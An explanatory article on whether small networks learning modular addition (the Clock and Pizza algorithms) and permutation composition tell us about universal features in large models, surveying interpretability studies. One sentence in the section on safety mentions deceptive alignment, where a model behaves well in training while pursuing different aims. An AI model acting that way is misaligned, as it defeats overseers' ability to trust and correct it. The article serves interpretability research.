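# Whether the diversity of algorithms in small networks tells us anything about universal features in large models

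## The universality hypothesis and two algorithms for modular addition

The universality hypothesis is the conjecture that different neural networks trained on similar data learn the same features and circuits. A neural network is a program made of many simple units joined by numerical weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are right, but nobody specifies how the finished network reaches its answers. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a curved edge in a photograph, often as a direction or a low-dimensional shape in its activations (the numbers its units produce). A circuit is a part of the network that carries out a recognizable computation. "Mechanism" is a looser term for how a network computes its answer, which can be described in terms of its features, its circuits or the algorithm they carry out. Two networks may share a mechanism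 at one of these levels and differ at another, which explains much of the disagreement over universality.

The universality hypothesis is part of mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internal workings of trained networks to explain their behavior. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists it among the core hypotheses. Large models are hard to analyze, so part of the debate has relied on tiny networks that learn only addition modulo a fixed number. Researchers have reported two different algorithms in such networks, called Clock and Pizza.

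### Origins of the hypothesis

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers with the same architecture on the same photographs, varying only the random starting weights. The networks had nearly identical accuracies, between 58.65% and 58.84%. Li and colleagues then matched each unit in one network with the unit in another whose activations correlated with it most closely over a large set of images. Some units had almost perfect matches, but 17% of units in the first layer and 92% in the fourth had no match with a correlation above 0.5.

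Part of that mismatch comes from comparing single units. In the first two layers, a weighted sum of a few units in one network (about five on average in the first layer and two or three in the second) predicted a unit in the other quite well. The networks had learned the same small subspaces but divided them differently among their units. In the deeper layers these predictions worked poorly, and Li and colleagues could not tell whether the features there were unique to each network or the method was too weak to match them.

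Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) gave the hypothesis its present form in *Zoom In*, an essay that made three deliberately speculative claims about neural networks. The third was that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They had found curve detectors, and units that respond to fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other, in four well-known image models of different design, but they called this evidence anecdotal. They also explained that correlations between units would not be enough to show universality, because a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies would fire on many of the same pictures and still be different features. A proper test would identify features in several layers of several models, and then show that the same pattern of weights connects them in each.

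### Why the answer matters for large models

Olah and colleagues wrote that if universality held in the strongest sense, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and recognize its entries across models. If it were mostly false, researchers would have to study a handful of models of particular importance to society and hope that those models stopped changing every year. Olah and colleagues also considered intermediate cases, in which some lessons transfer between models and others have to be learned from scratch.

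The universality hypothesis matters in practice because interpreting networks by hand is laborious. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer network adds numbers modulo 113, and noted that even this took significant manual effort. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, argue that if the hypothesis holds, what researchers learn from small models will transfer to the models people actually use. If it fails, they say, small models may still teach some general principles, but the field should shift its effort to automated methods that work directly on large models.

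Universality also matters for safety. Barez and colleagues argue that measures based on behavior alone are not robust against failures such as deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well in training while its real aims are different. That is a reason to inspect a model's internals, but a method based on one model's internals is much less useful if the next model's are different. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) also worry, in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, that if small networks can learn unrelated circuits for one task, a large language model may contain many such circuits for the same task at once, and finding them all could be combinatorially hard.

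Chughtai and colleagues distinguish two forms of universality. In the strong form, the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. In the weak form, models share common principles but implement them in somewhat arbitrary ways. They studied networks that learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group, a family of tasks that includes modular addition and the composition of permutations. They reported that every network used the same general algorithm, but that its components varied with the seed and the architecture. They took this as compelling evidence for the weak form and against the strong one. Later work challenged even the weak form. According to McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, other researchers took apart networks trained on permutations under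 identical conditions and found a different kind of circuit.

### Modular addition and the networks that learn it

Modular addition is the task of computing the remainder of a + b after division by a fixed number p. With p = 12, it works like the hours on a clock face, so a meeting that starts at 10 and lasts 3 hours ends at 1. It is a toy task, a small, fully specified problem used to study networks that researchers can analyze completely. For p = 113, there are only 12,769 pairs of inputs, so researchers can run a trained network on every pair.

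Most of the networks in question are small transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A few terms describe what happens inside them.

- The embedding of a number is the list of values, 128 of them in the network of Nanda and colleagues, that stands for that number inside the network. Training sets these values.
- Attention passes information from one position of the input to another. It computes weights that fix how much of each position's content to pass on, and normally those weights themselves depend on the input.
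- The MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron) forms weighted sums of what it receives and puts each sum through a simple nonlinear function. Here that function is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero.
- A logit is the score the network gives to a candidate answer before the scores become probabilities. The candidate with the highest logit is the network's answer.
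- A seed is the random number that fixes a training run's initial weights and data order.
- Hyperparameters are the settings an experimenter picks before training, such as the width of the layers or the learning rate.

The inputs reach the network as arbitrary labels, with nothing to indicate that 3 comes after 2. After training, though, the embeddings usually place the numbers on a circle when viewed in the right two dimensions. The number a sits at the point (cos(wa), sin(wa)), where w = 2πk/p. The whole number k is the frequency, which counts how many times the embedding goes round the circle as the input runs from 0 to p - 1. With p = 12 and k = 1, the numbers are arranged as on a clock face, with 30 degrees between neighbors. With k = 5, each step covers 150 degrees, and the twelve numbers still occupy twelve separate places, but in a shuffled order. A circle suits the task because p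 steps along it lead back to the start, just as adding p leaves the remainder unchanged.

A network usually has several such circles, in different dimensions of the embedding. The frequencies k and p - k give mirror images of the same circle, so 56 distinct circles are possible for p = 113.

### Clock

Nanda and colleagues discovered the mechanism now known as Clock, which they called Fourier multiplication. At a single frequency it runs as follows.

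1. Embed a and b on the circle as (cos(wa), sin(wa)) and (cos(wb), sin(wb)).
2. Add the two angles. Networks have no operation for adding angles, but the trigonometric identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) - sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb) give the same result through products of coordinates.
3. For each candidate c, compute cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc). This equals cos(w(a+b-c)), which is the logit. It reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct remainder.

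The third step only needs a weighted sum, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed weights. The second step is harder because the network has to multiply a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. Attention can do this because its weights depend on the inputs and multiply the content it passes on. In the network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed, two of the four attention heads (parallel copies of the attention operation) each computed such products at one frequency, and the MLP layer computed the rest.

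Their evidence was unusually complete for this field. The network was trained on 30% of all pairs modulo 113 and answered nearly all the others correctly. It used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) in its computation. A weighted sum of five terms of the form cos(w(a+b-c)) accounted for 95% of the variance in the logits over all inputs and candidate answers. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the logits seriously hurt performance, while deleting the others did no harm and in some tests helped slightly.

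They then repeated the training with four other seeds. All four networks used the same algorithm, but one had the frequencies 2, 9, 19 and 31 and another had 40, 44 and 53. So even before anyone had described Pizza, whether the networks had learned the same thing depended on whether one compared their algorithms or their frequencies.

### Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues named the Clock algorithm and described a second one, Pizza. They trained networks much like Nanda's, some with constant attention weights. Constant attention can add the two input embeddings but cannot multiply them. Pizza uses only their sum, or equivalently their average.

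1. Embed a and b on the circle, exactly as in Clock.
2. Take the midpoint of the two points. It lies inside the circle, at cos(w(a-b)/2) times (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)).
3. Read the answer from the line through the center on which the midpoint lies. All pairs with the same remainder have midpoints on the same line, and the regions closest to each line look like opposite slices of a pizza.

The line has two ends, and the midpoint may fall on either side of the center. Both sides mean the same answer, so the network has to ignore the sign, and for that it needs the absolute value. This is cheap for an MLP layer: the absolute value of x is ReLU(x) + ReLU(-x). There is also the matter of half angles, since the midpoint points along w(a+b)/2 and the output needs w(a+b). Zhong and colleagues showed that absolute values deal with this too, because |cos(t)| - |sin(t)| is approximately cos(2t).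 Taking the absolute horizontal coordinate of the midpoint minus the absolute vertical one therefore gives roughly |cos(w(a-b)/2)| cos(w(a+b)), and the same trick with the axes turned by 45 degrees gives the matching sine. The final readout is a weighted sum, as in Clock, and the logit comes out as

|cos(w(a-b)/2)| cos(w(a+b-c)).

This is Clock's logit multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the center, which depends on how far apart the inputs lie. One can think of this distance as the strength of the signal.

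With p = 12 and k = 1, the inputs to 10 + 3 sit at 300 and 90 degrees. Clock adds these angles to get 390 degrees, which is the same as 30 degrees, the angle for the number 1. The logit for 1 is 1.00, and the neighboring candidates 0 and 2 get 0.87. Pizza takes the midpoint of the two inputs, which lies on the line for the answer 1, at 15 degrees (half of 30). But the midpoint is only 0.26 from the center, so the logit for 1 is 0.26 and its neighbors get 0.22. For 0 + 1, which has the same answer, Pizza's logit for 1 is 0.97.

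| Sum | Angles of the inputs | Clock: total angle | Pizza: direction of midpoint | Pizza: strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 + 1 = 1 | 0° and 30° | 30° | 15° | 0.97 |
| 5 + 8 = 1 | 150° and 240° | 30° | 195° | 0.71 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 300° and 90° | 30° | 15° | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 = 8 | 30° and 210° | 240° | none | 0 |

The midpoint for 5 + 8 falls on the far side of the center, at 195 degrees, but taking the absolute value gives the same answer. This circle can't give the answer to 1 + 7, because the two points lie opposite each other and their midpoint is the center. The pairs 2 and 8 and 3 and 9 also have their midpoints at the center, although their sums are 10 and 0. Clock avoids this problem because its logit for the correct answer is 1 whatever the inputs.

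### Why networks use several frequencies

Clock also benefits from using more than one circle, but for a different reason. With p = 113 and k = 14, a candidate that is 8 away from the correct answer gets a logit of 0.998, almost the same as the correct answer's 1. At k = 35, the same candidate gets -0.99. Every frequency's cosine peaks at the correct answer, but the wrong candidates that score almost as high differ between frequencies, so adding the logits makes the correct answer stand out.

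For Pizza, the extra circles also fill in the blind spot, because two inputs that lie nearly opposite each other on one circle will generally lie at some other angle on the next. On a circle with frequency k, two inputs that differ by d have strength |cos(πkd/p)|. One network that Zhong and colleagues trained on p = 59 had three main circles, with frequencies 17, 3 and 44. Inputs 26 apart, such as 4 and 30, have strengths of 0.03, 0.53 and 0.34 on them. The first circle is almost useless for this pair, so the answer comes from the other two. When Zhong and colleagues cut the network's embeddings down to one circle, accuracy fell to 32.8%, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

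This repair depends on p being odd, as it is in these experiments, because then no two inputs are exactly opposite. It fails on the clock face. For 1 + 7, every odd frequency gives zero strength, and every even frequency gives full strength but places 2 and 8 at the same point, so the network could not tell the right answer, 8, from 2. A variant that Zhong and colleagues call the accompanying pizza does help. It embeds the inputs at twice the frequency, reads the output at the original frequency, and reverses the sign. The numbers 1 and 7 then both land at 60 degrees, and the reversal turns this into 240 degrees, the position of 8. The variant pushes nearby pairs toward the wrong answer, so it has to be weighted less than the main circle. Zhong and colleagues found such circles in their p = 59 network, although these contributed little to its final predictions.

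Clock and Pizza networks can both answer every pair correctly, so we can't tell from accuracy which algorithm a network uses. Researchers disagree about whether this difference between small networks tells us anything about the features and circuits of large ones. On one view, if changing the architecture or hyperparameters is enough to change the algorithm learned for such a simple task, a mechanism found in one large model may not recur in another. McCracken and colleagues and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues reply that Clock and Pizza networks carry out the same algorithm at the right level of description, and so are not a counterexample to universality. Others object that tiny networks trained on highly symmetric tasks are a poor test, because they have many equally good solutions and therefore exaggerate the diversity to expect in large models.

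## The view that mechanisms depend on hyperparameters

Zhong and colleagues concluded that small changes to a network's hyperparameters or starting weights can lead it to learn a qualitatively different algorithm, even on the same training data. They recommended mapping which algorithms arise under which settings, as well as describing individual networks.

### How to tell Clock from Pizza

Their main comparison was between two one-layer transformers that add numbers modulo 59. Both have embeddings of 128 values, four attention heads and an MLP layer of 512 units. Model B has ordinary learned attention. Model A has constant attention, so it amounts to an MLP that receives the sum of the two embeddings. The networks trained on a random 80% of the 3,481 input pairs, and Zhong and colleagues discarded the minority of runs that did not answer all the remaining pairs correctly. By their analysis,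 Model A uses Pizza and Model B uses Clock. (One sentence of their paper, at the start of its fourth section, swaps the two labels, but the measurements show that this is a slip.)

*The Clock and the Pizza* defines two measures for classifying networks automatically. One of them, gradient symmetricity, compares how sensitive a logit is to each of the two inputs. For inputs a and b and a candidate answer c, it measures how fast the logit for c changes with each value in a's embedding, then does the same for b's. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two resulting lists of numbers, averaged over 100 random choices of a, b and c. Pizza uses only the sum of the embeddings, so the same small change to either has the same effect and the cosine is 1. Clock multiplies the embeddings, so the effect of changing one depends on the other. For an exact Clock on one circle, the cosine is cos(w(a-b)),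 which averages to zero over all pairs. Model A scored 99.37% and Model B 33.36%. Model B's score rules out a pure Pizza, but it is also well above the zero expected of an exact Clock.

Distance irrelevance measures how little the logit of the correct answer depends on the difference between the inputs, a - b. To calculate it, one finds the standard deviation of the correct logits among pairs with the same difference, averages this over all differences, and divides by the standard deviation over all pairs. The result is between 0 and 1, and it is 0 if the difference fully determines the correct logit, as it does in Pizza. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B 0.85. Zhong and colleagues regard values up to 0.4 as typical of Pizza and higher values as typical of Clock.

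Distance irrelevance is undefined for an exact Clock, because every correct logit is the same and the ratio becomes zero divided by zero. It works on trained networks only because their correct logits vary for other reasons. When Zhong and colleagues reduced Model B to a single circle, its correct logits varied with a + b, which the Clock formula does not predict. They suspected that the network's final readout was imperfect. When distance irrelevance and gradient symmetricity disagree, they take low distance irrelevance as the deciding sign of Pizza and use high gradient symmetricity only to rule out Clock.

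The most direct evidence came from restricting the embeddings to one circle at a time and comparing the resulting logits with the two formulas. For Model A's three main circles, the Pizza formula explained 99.18%, 99.18% and 99.28% of the variance over all inputs and candidate answers, and the Clock formula explained about 75%. Because the formulas differ only by the factor |cos(w(a-b)/2)|, the Clock formula would explain about 80% of the variance even for a perfect Pizza network, so the 75% does not mean that Model A is three-quarters Clock.

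The models' errors also match the two algorithms. With one circle left, Model A's accuracy fell to zero at the input differences where Pizza has blind spots, while Model B's accuracy did not depend on the difference. With three circles left, Model B answered every pair correctly, but Model A did not. All this evidence strongly suggests that Model A produces Pizza's logits. The evidence that Model B is a Clock is less complete, because Zhong and colleagues published variance figures only for Model A.

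### The boundary between the algorithms

To find out what determines which algorithm a network learns, Zhong and colleagues introduced the attention rate, a setting from 0 to 1 that blends constant attention with ordinary learned attention. At rate α, each attention weight is α times the learned weight plus (1 - α). Model A has a rate of 0 and Model B a rate of 1. They trained one-layer networks with a width (the number of values in an embedding) of 128 at random attention rates, then also varied the width from 32 to 512.

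Among the networks with circular embeddings, those with low attention rates mostly learned Pizza and those with high rates mostly learned Clock. The change was fairly sharp, and when Zhong and colleagues plotted attention rate against width, the boundary was almost a straight line. Wider networks needed a higher attention rate to learn Clock. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the balance between the linear layers and attention, since extra width makes the linear layers more capable while an attention weight is still a single number. They also suggest that some networks near the boundary are hybrids that use Clock for some circles and Pizza for others.

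The same two algorithms and the same kind of boundary still appeared when researchers replaced the ReLU with a smoother function, gave a and b separate embeddings, or added an equals sign to the input. In networks with no attention, however, how the two embeddings entered the MLP layer mattered a great deal. Networks that received them side by side, instead of added together, were more likely to have non-circular embeddings and generally had very high distance irrelevance. The diagnosis can also depend on when in training researchers examine the network. In one run with full attention, a Pizza-like pattern appeared early and then faded.

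### Networks without circles

Zhong and colleagues left most of the networks out of their main plots. To compare Clock with Pizza, they included only networks whose embeddings passed a strict test of circularity. The test measures how closely the values along each of the four directions in which the embeddings vary most follow a single cosine wave, and a network needed a score of at least 99.5% to pass. Among one-layer transformers, 34.31% passed. The pass rates for those with two, three and four layers were 9.95%, 11.55% and 6.08%.

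Some of the excluded networks arranged the numbers along a line, and others along a looping curve in three dimensions. Zhong and colleagues left these networks' algorithms for future work. These networks may be the best evidence that training can reach many solutions, since Clock and Pizza together describe only about a third of the one-layer networks and far fewer of the deeper ones. But nobody has shown that each odd-looking embedding corresponds to a different algorithm. For example, a network with two circles of nearly equal size could fail the test because the directions of greatest variation may mix the two frequencies.

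A smaller experiment shows how a hyperparameter can affect the shape of the embeddings. In *Clustering and Alignment*, Muşat (2024) trained networks with constant attention and two-dimensional embeddings to add modulo 17. The experiment used four settings of weight decay (a rule that shrinks weights during training), with 100 random starts at each. The embeddings formed circles in 0, 1, 12 and 18 of the 100 networks at the four settings. The other networks tended to form grids, often imperfect ones, in which pairs with the same remainder have similar embedding sums.

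Muşat's explanation is that weight decay keeps the weights and biases of the linear layer small, so the lines dividing one answer from the next pass close to the center. That favors a circle, where sums with the same remainder lie along a line through the center, as in Pizza. In a simulation that replaced the embeddings with particles, strengthening the force toward such lines raised the number of circles out of 100 from 0 to 17 and then to 56.

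However, most of these networks had not learned the task well, so their diversity is weak evidence about networks that get every answer right. At the settings that produced any circular networks, those networks averaged between 60.4% and 77.4% accuracy on pairs held back from training, depending on the setting, while the others averaged between 18.2% and 51.6%.

### Networks that compose permutations

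A similar dispute arose over another task on a mathematical group, composing permutations. The network receives two reorderings of a list and has to give the result of doing one after the other. The 120 permutations of five items form the group S5.

Chughtai and colleagues trained MLPs and transformers on seven groups, with four seeds for each combination. They reported the same general algorithm in all of the networks. It turns each element of the group into a matrix, multiplies the matrices for the two inputs, and compares the product with the matrix for each candidate answer. An assignment of matrices to elements is called a representation if multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements. Clock is the special case in which the matrices are rotations, and each frequency gives a different representation. A network can use any selection of its group's representations.

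Chughtai and colleagues found that the representations varied across 50 networks trained on S5 with different seeds. The two most common were the sign representation, which only records whether a permutation is odd or even, and the four-dimensional standard representation. Others appeared less often, a six-dimensional one never appeared, and some networks used more than two. The order in which networks learned them also varied. They concluded that "interpreting a single network is insufficient for understanding behavior across networks." Because only the seed differed among these runs, fixing the architecture and the hyperparameters would not remove this variation. On their account, though, the networks all use the same algorithm with different features.

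In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the setup for permutations of five and six items but reached a different conclusion about the algorithm. Apart from the sign representation, they found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices. In their account, the neurons (the units of the hidden layer) respond to cosets, which are sets of permutations with something in common, such as moving item 1 to place 5.

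One of their neurons helps check whether the combined permutation moves item 1 to place 5. This happens exactly when the first permutation moves item 1 to the place from which the second moves an item to place 5. The neuron adds one number for each input (4, 2, 0, -2 or -4), depending on these intermediate places, with the signs arranged so that matching places cancel. If the sum is nonzero, item 1 does not end up in place 5. The ReLU removes negative sums, so other neurons with the signs reversed are needed to detect those. Checking all 25 combinations of item and place in this way is enough to identify the permutation.

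Stander and colleagues tested this on 128 networks for S5 and 100 for S6. Over 99.2% of the neurons showed some concentration on cosets, in most cases almost perfect. Removing the neurons that showed none left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S5 networks. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to 0%, while reversing both left it at 100%, as expected if the neurons depend on the two contributions canceling. Replacing the ReLU with the absolute value reduced the networks' error, which makes sense if the neurons detect whether a sum is zero. Stander and colleagues argued that the matrix account would not predict this.

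Two teams had studied the same task with the same architecture and described different algorithms. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) found structure that both had missed. For a given representation, many neurons are built from a small set of vectors that the representation's matrices permute. For the standard representation of S5, the smallest such set has five vectors. Such a neuron uses a single representation and gives constant values on cosets, which accounts for both teams' main observations.

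Wu and colleagues then put the explanations to an unusually strict test by turning each one into a program that computes a guaranteed minimum for a network's accuracy without running the network on every input. An explanation that captures what the network does should give a guarantee close to the true accuracy. They trained 100 networks on S5, all with a true accuracy of essentially 100%. The coset explanation gave a guarantee of 0% for every network. Their own explanation gave at least 95% for 45 of them, but 0% for about half.

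An explanation can be correct even if its guarantee is 0%, since the calculation may have been too pessimistic. In many of the failed cases, however, Wu and colleagues could see that the network did not match their explanation. Some neurons that should have shared a direction did not, or some combinations of vectors were missing. They claim to understand only about half of their networks.

This history is weaker evidence than it first appears that mechanisms depend on hyperparameters. Chughtai and Stander disagreed about how to describe networks trained in the same way, so their disagreement cannot show that changing the settings changes the algorithm. Wu and colleagues also explained part of the variation between seeds. A minimal circuit for the standard representation needs 25 neurons, while one for its less common four-dimensional relative needs 100, and across the representations of S5,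 networks more often learn those that need fewer neurons. This leaves the half of the networks that the unified account did not explain, even though they had the same architecture and task as the rest.

### The argument from toy networks to large models

McCracken and colleagues wrote that the universality hypothesis "appeared untenable" after these studies, though they went on to defend it. The argument for extending the results from toy models to language models has four steps.

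1. Networks that perform a task equally well can use different mechanisms.
2. Small changes in design or training can decide which mechanism a network learns.
3. Large models have more freedom than toy networks in how they perform a task.
4. A mechanism found in one large model therefore need not recur in another.

Two networks can be equally accurate and still use different mechanisms. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) used training to find several different programs that people can read and compare, all for the same task, and then trained networks with two to six layers to carry them out. This proves that different mechanisms are possible, but the training pushed the networks toward them. Models A and B are more informative on this point because nobody trained them to use a particular algorithm.

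Much depends on whether removing attention counts as a small change. It is a single setting in the code, but it takes away the component that Clock uses for multiplication. Zhong and colleagues note that Model A can be understood as an MLP. It is not very surprising that a network without a multiplier finds a method that needs no multiplication, and large language models do not normally differ from one another in this way.

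The results for width are better evidence. Width is an ordinary hyperparameter, and widening a network at a fixed intermediate attention rate can switch it from Clock to Pizza. But intermediate rates exist only in the experiment. Ordinary transformers have an attention rate of 1, and the evidence on how much the algorithm varies at that rate is mixed. Nanda and colleagues examined five networks and concluded that they used different frequencies but the same algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained 703 networks of each type and found that those with full attention spread widely on both of Zhong's measures and overlapped with those with constant attention. This suggests considerable variation between seeds, but it also makes the distinction between the two algorithms less clear.

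If the boundary kept rising linearly with width, it would eventually reach an attention rate of 1, and ordinary transformers beyond that width would learn Pizza. To test this, Zhong and colleagues trained networks of width 1,024 with full attention. "After several tries" they obtained a circular one with a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 0.995, which makes it a Pizza by their criteria. So Pizza does not require constant attention. They did not report the number of tries or what the other networks had learned, so the result does not show how often wide networks learn Pizza.

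The line may also not apply to language models because their designers usually add attention heads as they add width, whereas every network in the sweep had four heads, whatever its width. If the line reflects the balance between attention and the linear layers, extra heads could shift it. The line also describes only one-layer networks with circular embeddings, and few of the deeper networks had circular embeddings.

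Circles became rarer in networks with two or more layers, which is the best support for the idea that larger models have more ways to perform a task. Other results count against it. Chughtai and colleagues found that transformers consistently learned fewer representations than MLPs, despite having more parameters. McCracken and colleagues found that an MLP with one hidden layer and fixed inputs learns nearly all the available frequencies (29 for p = 59), but only a handful once it has trainable embeddings or a second hidden layer. They also found that secondary frequencies in individual neurons fade as networks get wider. Training may therefore favor a narrower range of solutions even when extra capacity makes more of them possible.

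A few good counterexamples are enough to show that mechanisms need not recur across models, which gives researchers a reason to check a second model before generalizing from the first. But results from networks that add modulo 59 don't show how often that check will fail in language models, because that depends on those models' tasks and training.

Such checks are still uncommon. According to *Position* (2026), which calls for research on how mechanisms form during training, researchers who find a circuit in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, typically do not know whether it exists in the larger GPT-2 Medium or in a copy trained from a different seed. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) attributes the difficulty to the lack of a coherent account of when two models will share a mechanism, or of what it means for two circuits to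 be the same.

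## The view that Clock and Pizza are one algorithm

In two papers, overlapping teams defend universality against the argument from Clock and Pizza. McCracken and colleagues studied individual neurons and concluded that all these networks follow the same abstract algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues studied groups of neurons that share a frequency, and concluded that constant and learned attention lead to the same geometry. They also claim that the Clock circuit, as Zhong and colleagues described it, does not arise naturally.

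### The simple neuron model

Both papers concentrate on a neuron's preactivation, the weighted sum it receives before the ReLU. In the simple neuron model, this sum is a wave in a plus a wave in b, both with the same frequency k:

cos(w(a - s)) + cos(w(b - t)), where w = 2πk/p.

The numbers s and t set the neuron's two phases and are the inputs at which its waves peak. The neuron's weight to each candidate answer c is proportional to cos(w(c - s - t)), so the weight is largest for s + t. For example, a neuron with s = t = 10 responds most to 10 + 10 and has its largest weight to 20.

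The neuron also responds to inputs near 10, but "near" depends on the frequency. With p = 59 and k = 17, going from 10 to 11 moves 104 degrees round the circle, and the wave falls from 1 to -0.24. Going from 10 to 17 moves two full turns and 6 degrees, so the wave falls only to 0.99. For this neuron, the nearest neighbors of 10 are 3 and 17.

When the inputs are listed in the order 0, 7, 14, 21 and so on, the wave completes just one cycle, as if its frequency were 1. McCracken and colleagues call this remapping. The right step is the number that, when multiplied by the frequency, leaves remainder 1 on division by 59. For frequency 17 the step is 7, because 17 × 7 = 119 = 2 × 59 + 1. After remapping, neurons from an MLP and from Zhong's Models A and B look much the same.

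Remapping accounts for the variation that Nanda and colleagues saw between seeds, since a circuit at frequency 9 is a circuit at frequency 14 with the inputs in a different order. But it can't turn a Clock into a Pizza, because either can have any frequency. The argument that the two are one algorithm depends on the claim that simple neurons describe both.

### Approximate cosets

The Chinese Remainder Theorem splits one modular sum into several smaller ones. A clock adds modulo 12, and 12 = 3 × 4. The sum 1 + 7 leaves remainder 2 modulo 3 and remainder 0 modulo 4. The numbers on the clock with remainder 2 modulo 3 are 2, 5, 8 and 11, and those with remainder 0 modulo 4 are 0, 4 and 8, so the answer is 8, the only number in both lists. Each list is a coset, which here means a set of numbers with the same remainder.

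A simple neuron can pick out an exact coset if its frequency shares a factor with p. With p = 66 and k = 11, inputs that are 6 apart land on the same point of the circle, so the neuron responds only to the remainder modulo 6. A prime such as 59 has no such frequencies. McCracken and colleagues therefore introduce approximate cosets, which are runs of numbers that land next to each other on the circle, such as 3, 10, 17 and 24 for k = 17. The neuron responds almost equally to neighboring numbers, and the ReLU sets its output to zero for numbers on the far side of the circle.

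They call the resulting algorithm the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

1. Use a handful of frequencies.
2. At each frequency, let neurons with different phases pick out approximate cosets that contain a + b.
3. Add up the neurons' votes. The correct answer is in all of these sets, so it gets the highest logit.

In the earlier example with p = 113, numbers that differ by 8 are neighbors at k = 14 but far apart at k = 35, so the second frequency rules out a candidate that the first can't.

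McCracken and colleagues compare Clock and Pizza to programs that implement breadth-first search, a standard method for exploring a graph, with different data structures. They accept that the two circuits may differ greatly in detail. By "algorithm" they mean the strategy of the whole network, whereas Zhong and colleagues used the word for the computation at a single frequency, so the two groups' claims conflict less than they first appear to.

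The definition of an approximate coset is very permissive, because a run can have any length, up to the entire set of inputs. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that every sinusoidal neuron satisfies their theorem about activating on approximate cosets. The theorem therefore adds little to the observation that the neurons are sinusoidal.

McCracken and colleagues count opposite results as strong evidence for the algorithm. Networks trained modulo 66 preferred frequencies that give exact cosets. But across 100,000 seeds of MLPs trained modulo 91 (7 × 13), all frequencies were about equally common, as they were for the prime 89. The researchers argue that this second result shows networks learn the same thing for prime and composite moduli.

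### The number of frequencies

The algorithm does make one quantitative prediction. If each of m frequencies contributes a cosine of height 1, the correct answer's logit is m. McCracken and colleagues ask how many randomly chosen frequencies are needed for every wrong answer to fall short by more than δm, with probability at least ρ. Their answer is

m > [2 ln p - 2 ln(2 - 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) - 1].

For p = 59, δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the numerator is 8.16 + 3.22 = 11.37 and the denominator is 3.45 - 1 = 2.45. The ratio is 4.65, so five frequencies are enough. The correct logit is then 5, and with at least 90% probability every other logit is below 4.5.

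This estimate is rough because the proof replaces each cosine with a parabola and approximates factorials. McCracken and colleagues describe the argument as a heuristic. Without the factorial approximation, the same estimate gives four frequencies. They also say it is unclear which values of δ and ρ describe real networks, so the formula can't predict an exact count. Its more useful prediction is that the count grows with the logarithm of p. At p = 4,999, the same settings require only nine frequencies.

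Results from trained networks support this. McCracken and colleagues varied p up to 4,013 for transformers and 4,999 for MLPs, and logarithmic curves fitted the average number of frequencies very well. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, a workshop abstract by Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, adds that the curves for constant and learned attention are nearly identical.

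That is good evidence of a regularity across architectures. But it doesn't show that Clock and Pizza are the same algorithm, because both, as originally described, need several frequencies. The formula also assumes that every frequency contributes equally, which fits Clock's logits better than Pizza's.

### How well simple neurons fit

McCracken and colleagues tested the simple neuron model by replacing neurons with their fitted waves and checking whether the network still worked. They trained MLPs and transformers with one to four layers, using ten learning rates, a wide range of weight decays, and ten seeds for each combination. A combination passed only if all ten networks kept 100% accuracy after the replacement.

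In MLPs, simple waves in a and b were enough to fit the neurons in every layer for most settings. In transformers, they were enough only in the first layer. Neurons in later layers could follow these simple waves, a wave in a + b, or a combination of the two. When McCracken and colleagues added waves in a + b to the fits for those layers, they passed again for most settings.

A wave in a + b is a second-order term, because expanding it gives products of a wave in a and a wave in b. Clock computes this term in its second step. Any network that solves the task this way must produce the term before the output, so its presence in later layers is expected. The dispute is over whether it is already present in the input to the first MLP layer.

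### Why phases produce a disc or a torus

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues take all the first-layer neurons with one frequency and treat their preactivations as the coordinates of a point. Each pair of inputs gives one point, and together the points form a shape. For simple neurons, this shape depends almost entirely on the phases, although with hundreds of neurons it could in principle be very complicated.

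Suppose first that every neuron has equal phases, s = t. Its preactivation is then

(cos(wa) + cos(wb)) cos(ws) + (sin(wa) + sin(wb)) sin(ws).

The neurons differ only in s, so cos(wa) + cos(wb) and sin(wa) + sin(wb) together determine the input to every neuron. These two numbers are the coordinates of the sum of the two embedded points, which is twice Pizza's midpoint. The sums for different a and b fill a disc.

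If s and t vary independently from neuron to neuron, the two inputs no longer combine in this way, and the neurons depend on the four numbers cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). The first two give the position of a on one circle, and the other two give the position of b on another. Together, the two positions define a point on a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut.

Adding the two cosines together and the two sines together turns the torus into the disc, so the disc is a linear projection of the torus. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues see this as what connects the architectures. They suggest that universality may mean that networks learn either the same shape or linear projections of it.

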